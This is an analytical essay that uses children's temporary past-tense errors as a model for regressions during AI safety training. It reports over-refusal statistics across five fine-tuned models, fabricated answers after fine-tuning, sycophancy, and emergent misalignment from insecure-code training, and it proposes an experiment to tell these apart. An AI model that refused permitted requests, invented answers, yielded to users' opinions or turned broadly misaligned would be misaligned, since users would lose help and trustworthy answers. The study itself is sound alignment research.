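A decline can have many causes, including chance, a change in the data and general damage to the network. Four marks together suggest that a rule has temporarily overridden something the learner could already do:

1. The learner handled the affected items correctly before.
2. Its errors on them follow the rule.
3. Its performance on regular items keeps improving.
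4. It recovers without a change in the training data.

Earlier correct answers are weak evidence of learning if the learner would have given them anyway, as with "is" in the agreement sentences. A researcher can check this by training a second copy without the exceptions. If that copy does equally well on the exceptions early in training, the original had not learned them by then. The form of the test also matters, because a model that chooses between two sentences will be right half the time by guessing, whereas a network that has to generate a past tense from scratch will almost never produce "went" by chance.

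Errors that follow the rule are evidence against simple forgetting. They should also run mostly in one direction, with the learner applying the rule to exceptions. Kirov and Cotterell note that children rarely do the reverse and treat a regular verb as irregular, for example by saying "pang" for "pinged". A researcher can't tell from a two-option test what kind of error a learner makes, because each item has only one wrong answer. The researcher then has to predict which items the rule will get wrong and check that errors concentrate there, as they did in sentences with a misleading nearby noun.

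Continued improvement on regular items helps rule out general damage, such as that caused by a training step so large that it disrupts everything the network has learned. It also means the overall score may rise during a regression. Suppose 85% of items are regular, and accuracy on them rises from 60% to 90% while accuracy on the exceptions falls from 70% to 30%. Overall accuracy then rises from 61.5% to 81%.

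The model has to recover without new data, because extra examples of the exceptions could repair almost any failure. The decline should also occur on unchanged data, a condition that Rumelhart and McClelland's network did not meet. Even when the data stay the same, changes in other training settings can affect performance. Liu and colleagues gradually increased the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, over roughly the first 300 million tokens. At least some of their dips occurred during that period, so the changing rate may have contributed.

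No network described here clearly has all four marks. Sabatelli's has the last three, but its early success may be accidental. The reversals on "cling" in Kirov and Cotterell's network may come closest, though results on one verb could vary by chance. A stronger experiment would test several hundred exceptions at every checkpoint, in many training runs, and score regular items separately. It would also include copies trained without the exceptions, to show how many the network gets right without having seen them.

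## Whether safety training passes through temporary regressions

Safety training could lead a model to make an error like a child's "goed". Suppose a model can answer "How do I kill a Python process?", then learns to refuse dangerous requests and starts refusing this one too. If it later answers the question again while still refusing requests about killing people, its behavior resembles that of a child who returns to "went". The rule "refuse dangerous requests" corresponds to the "-ed" rule, and harmless requests that look dangerous correspond to irregular verbs.

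The comparison is inexact because "went" is a real exception to the "-ed" rule, while the Python question is an exception only to a crude rule, such as "refuse whatever sounds dangerous". A model could therefore recover either by memorizing particular look-alikes or by learning a better rule about danger.

The opposite error is also possible. Most fine-tuning examples show a model helping, so the model being trained could learn "do what the user asks" and for a while help with requests it used to refuse. Sabatelli's network regressed most when exceptions were rarest, so refusals may be most likely to regress when they make up a small share of the training data.

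Four signs mark over-refusal as a rule-driven regression: the model previously answered harmless look-alikes, its new errors are refusals of look-alikes, it keeps getting better at refusing harmful requests, and it recovers as training continues on the same data. A convincing record would start with a model that already answers look-alikes and refuses harmful requests, since a model without safety training answers nearly everything.

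### A dip of one task

In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to avoid hazards, such as leaving a stove on, while controlling a simulated household robot. At six checkpoints of one run, the model safely completed 3.1, 18.8, 15.6, 25.0, 18.8 and 18.8% of the test tasks. There were only 32 tasks, so the dip from 18.8% to 15.6% at step 70 is a fall from six tasks to five.

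The standard error shows how far a measured rate typically falls from the true one by chance:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the true rate and n is the number of tasks. With 32 tasks and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. At a true rate of 18.8%, it is about 7 points, more than twice the size of the dip. Because both checkpoints attempted the same tasks, a better test would count how many tasks changed in each direction. If three went from safe to unsafe and two went the other way, chance could easily explain the difference.

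The share of tasks the robot completed, safely or not, also fell at step 70, from 65.6% to 59.4%. A rule-driven regression should not affect ordinary performance. The later fall from 25.0% to 18.8% may be chance too. Lee and colleagues used the same 32 tasks to pick the best checkpoint, and the highest of several noisy scores is usually higher than the true rate.

A second run, trained only to imitate safe actions, had a bigger dip. Safe completions fell from 21.9% at step 30 to 9.4% at step 60, then rose to 15.6% at step 90. But total completions, safe and unsafe, fell from 59.4% to 9.4%, then rose to 28.1%. At step 60 the robot completed only three tasks, all safely, which points to overtraining rather than a change in how it judged danger. Lee and colleagues describe a robot trained this way that correctly wiped a dirty plate and closed the fridge, then kept putting the same peach on the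 plate.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, recorded a temporary rise in unsafe responses during an exploratory run that trained a small reasoning model to be safer. The unsafe rate was 18.3, 21.4, 19.7, 17.6 and 16.3% at iterations 10 to 50. Such a pattern may mean little. In their main experiment, they tested the same finished models twice with the same recorded settings, and one model went from 3.0 points less safe than the original to 5.5 points safer. That 8.5-point swing is larger than the range in the exploratory run.

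Noise also produces humps more often than one might expect. If a model never changes and chance alone determines the order of its k scores, the probability that at least one score is higher than both its neighbors is:

P(hump) = 1 − 2ᵏ⁻¹ ÷ k!

With five scores, this is 87%. The exploratory record also doesn't separate harmful requests from look-alikes, so even a real hump would not show that a rule caused it.

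### Over-refusal in five models

A much larger record exists for models that can use Arabic. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, fine-tuned five models on a fixed mixture of 70% helpful answers and 30% refusals. They tested each model on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts before training and at three checkpoints:

| Model | Checkpoints (steps) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmful prompts refused (%) |
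|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0, 50, 100, 200 | 19.4, 39.9, 25.2, 19.5 | 86.2, 98.2, 93.7, 92.4 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 0, 50, 150, 300 | 28.8, 13.2, 19.5, 13.1 | 74.7, 86.5, 92.0, 88.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0, 50, 200, 313 | 10.6, 35.1, 42.4, 37.1 | 79.6, 96.7, 97.4, 96.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0, 50, 150, 313 | 9.5, 24.6, 36.0, 35.6 | 71.1, 93.0, 95.5, 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0, 50, 200, 313 | 8.3, 26.1, 39.8, 32.6 | 69.9, 95.3, 97.7, 96.7 |

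ALLaM's record looks most like a temporary regression. The model already distinguished fairly well between harmful and harmless prompts, then refused twice as many harmless ones, then returned to its original rate. With this many prompts the standard error is about half a percentage point, so sampling error can't explain a 20-point change. The training data did not change either.

However, as ALLaM went back to answering harmless prompts, it also refused fewer harmful ones, whereas a child who stops saying "goed" doesn't get worse at adding "-ed" to regular verbs. The model seems to have become too cautious and then less so. Its signal detection threshold went from −0.1 before training to −0.9, then −0.4 and −0.3, while its sensitivity rose from 2.0 to 2.3 by step 50 and then stayed about the same.

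The other models show the same link. Across the table, the two refusal rates moved in the same direction in nine of the ten intervals between trained checkpoints. Llama and the two Qwen models ended up refusing over three times as many harmless prompts as before training, so most of their over-refusal lasted to the end of these runs.

ALLaM's recovery is uncertain. Zbib and colleagues report elsewhere that it refused 28.1% of harmless prompts after training on this mixture. That figure may come from later in training, since ALLaM's checkpoints stop at step 200 while the other models' continue to 300 or beyond. If so, over-refusal rose again after the apparent recovery. If the figure comes from a separate run, the result varies a lot between runs. The published rates also combine all harmless prompts, so we can't tell whether the extra refusals fell mainly on prompts that sound dangerous.

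### Why the two kinds of refusal move together

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* offers an explanation that doesn't require a rule. When a model trains on a refusal of one request, the probability that it refuses another changes roughly in proportion to the similarity between them:

change in P(refuse new request) ∝ similarity(new request, training request)

Similarity here depends on how two requests affect the model's parameters, not on shared words. By this measure, harmful requests and look-alikes stayed highly similar throughout safety training. As Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to refuse more of 300 harmful requests, it also refused more of 250 look-alikes. This is close to what the exemplar model predicts.

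They also tracked the probability that the model would refuse, which can rise well before an actual refusal appears. For "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms", that probability reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training. This may have been a temporary effect, but the evidence is a single prompt.

Over-refusal does not seem to be a stage every model must go through. When the researchers first trained models to represent harmful requests and harmless look-alikes differently, ordinary safety training caused much less over-refusal. With this extra training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the look-alikes in OR-Bench, which the researchers had not trained on, compared with 34% without it. The share of safe responses to harmful requests barely changed (94% compared with 95%).

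Evidence from longer training also suggests that the cause of over-refusal persists. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) followed three models through five passes over the data. For 70–84% of the over-refused requests, harmful training examples pulled the model toward refusal strongly enough to outweigh other influences, and this share did not trend downward. However, that sample may underrepresent requests that a model had gone back to answering.

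There is also little sign of a sudden change inside the model. *SafeEvo* (2026) identified the components involved in refusal at successive checkpoints of Llama-3-8B and measured how much the sets overlapped. The set changed gradually. But the method can find different sets even at a single checkpoint, so some of the change may come from the method rather than from training.

### When a habit of answering overrides an exception

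The opposite error also occurs with honesty. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) describes a model that became much less honest after fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a set of questions with known answers. Models trained this way tend to make up an answer when they should say they don't know, as if they had learned "always give an answer". The model's internal activity still differed between questions it could answer and questions it couldn't, and 60 training updates on honesty examples restored much of its honesty. The errors fit a rule applied even to its exceptions, but both the decline and the recovery followed a change in the training data.

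The same problem affects comparisons between stages of a developer's training. Latif and colleagues tested released versions of OLMo 3, a model whose training process is public. On SORRY-Bench, the unsafe rate of its standard assistant version fell from 39.0% to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. The rate rose after training on pairs of better and worse responses, then fell to 3.9% after reinforcement learning. Each stage used different data and a different objective, so either could have caused the rise. Behavior can also improve in later stages, as it did during reinforcement learning in Anthropic's study.

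*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tracked sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion, across 85 checkpoints of an OLMo 3 model and compared it with other models. During most of pre-training, the questions a model gave way on at one checkpoint barely predicted which it would give way on at the next, with correlations of only 0.01–0.13 after allowing for how it answered without pressure. Within post-training, the correlations were 0.65–0.99 for the OLMo and Tülu 3 models. A question that goes from right to wrong and back during pre-training is therefore weak evidence of a regression, while a reversal during post-training deserves more attention.

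### How suddenly emergent misalignment appears

Researchers disagree about whether emergent misalignment involves a sudden change during training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and tested them every few steps. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both with over 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned in both runs.

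In the seven runs with misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average by the last checkpoint at which misalignment was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% by step 8 of 40 in both of its runs. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from continuing to train after the task is nearly learned, and that stopping early usually prevents it.

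Other results from the same work limit that conclusion. Models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned after learning only 38.6% of the task on average, and none learned 90% of it without becoming misaligned. In two runs on insecure code, truthfulness began to decline when the models had learned only 5.9% and 0% of the task. The researchers suggest that behavior closer in meaning to the training task changes earlier.

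Misalignment may also begin before it becomes statistically significant. Under adversarial prompts, a copy of Qwen3-235B whose training was stopped early behaved much like the fully trained one, so some of the change had probably already happened by then.

The task score can also make a gradual change look late. Suppose a model's probability of producing the training response rises from 95% to 99.9%. Its task score can hardly improve, but its loss falls from 0.051 to 0.001. If misalignment rises as the loss falls, it will seem to grow after the model has learned the task. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on training schedules, found that misalignment usually increased smoothly as the training loss fell, with some fluctuations. They also found that apparent differences between schedules shrank as they collected more test responses.

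*An Emergent Mirage* looked for a sudden change in the weights. Earlier researchers had reported that training turned sharply in a new direction as misalignment emerged. To measure such turns, the study compared the weights at each step with those five steps before and after:

turn = cosine(weights five steps later − weights now, weights five steps earlier − weights now)

The measure is −1 if training continues in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle, and 1 if it reverses. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The measure spiked around step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not coincide with a change in behavior or recur in later phases. Instead, the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was getting better or worse.

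These findings conflict less than they seem to. Schreiber and Goldstein measured when behavior changed relative to the coding task, while *An Emergent Mirage* tested whether one internal signal marked the change. Misalignment could become noticeable late in training without any abrupt change in the weights. The two studies also used different models and training subjects.

Neither study shows a temporary regression. In the insecure-code experiments, the affected models were still misaligned at the end of training. In the financial-advice experiment, the model recovered because the researchers switched the training data to good advice.

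### A measurement that could decide the matter

A developer could start with a model that already refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless look-alikes, then train ten copies on the same mixture of refusals and helpful answers, each in a different random order. The learning rate should stay constant after a short warm-up, so that a recovery can't come from smaller updates. Since ALLaM's over-refusal peaked at its first saved checkpoint, the developer should save a checkpoint every five steps at first and every 25 steps later.

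The developer would test every checkpoint on the same 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 look-alikes and 1,000 ordinary requests. If the model refuses about 20% of look-alikes, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is at most about 1.8 points, so a five-point rise would be unlikely to be chance. The worst of many noisy scores can look like a regression even when there is none, so the developer could use half of the look-alikes to find the worst checkpoint and the other half to measure its refusal rate. Repeating the tests on a few checkpoints would show how much scores vary when the model hasn't changed.

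The possible explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of look-alikes | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule temporarily overrides exceptions | Keep rising or stay high | Rise, then fall | Little change |
| The model becomes more cautious, then less | Rise, then fall | Rise, then fall | May show a smaller rise and fall |
| Overtraining | May rise or fall | May rise or fall | Answers get worse and stay worse |
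| Noise | No consistent pattern across runs | No consistent pattern across runs | No consistent pattern across runs |

If the model refuses nearly all harmful requests from the start, its refusal rate can barely rise, and the first two patterns become hard to tell apart. The developer should therefore include disguised harmful requests that the model sometimes answers.

The same records could show the opposite regression. If a permissive rule temporarily overrides refusals, the model should start helping with harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones well, then refuse again without any new examples of refusal in the training data.

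Judges should score harm as well as refusal, because a fall in refusals can overstate a loss of safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that models often respond safely to harmful requests without refusing. People reviewed 44 responses, collected by Zbib and colleagues, that did not effectively refuse harmful prompts, and judged only 25 of them harmful. Some of the others were confused or steered the user toward something safe.

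The developer could test how a model recovers from a rule-driven regression by training it on some look-alikes with helpful answers and holding out others. A model that memorizes exceptions would recover mainly on the look-alikes it was trained on and close variants of them. A model that learns a better rule about danger should recover about as well on the held-out look-alikes, including those that share few words or topics with the training examples.
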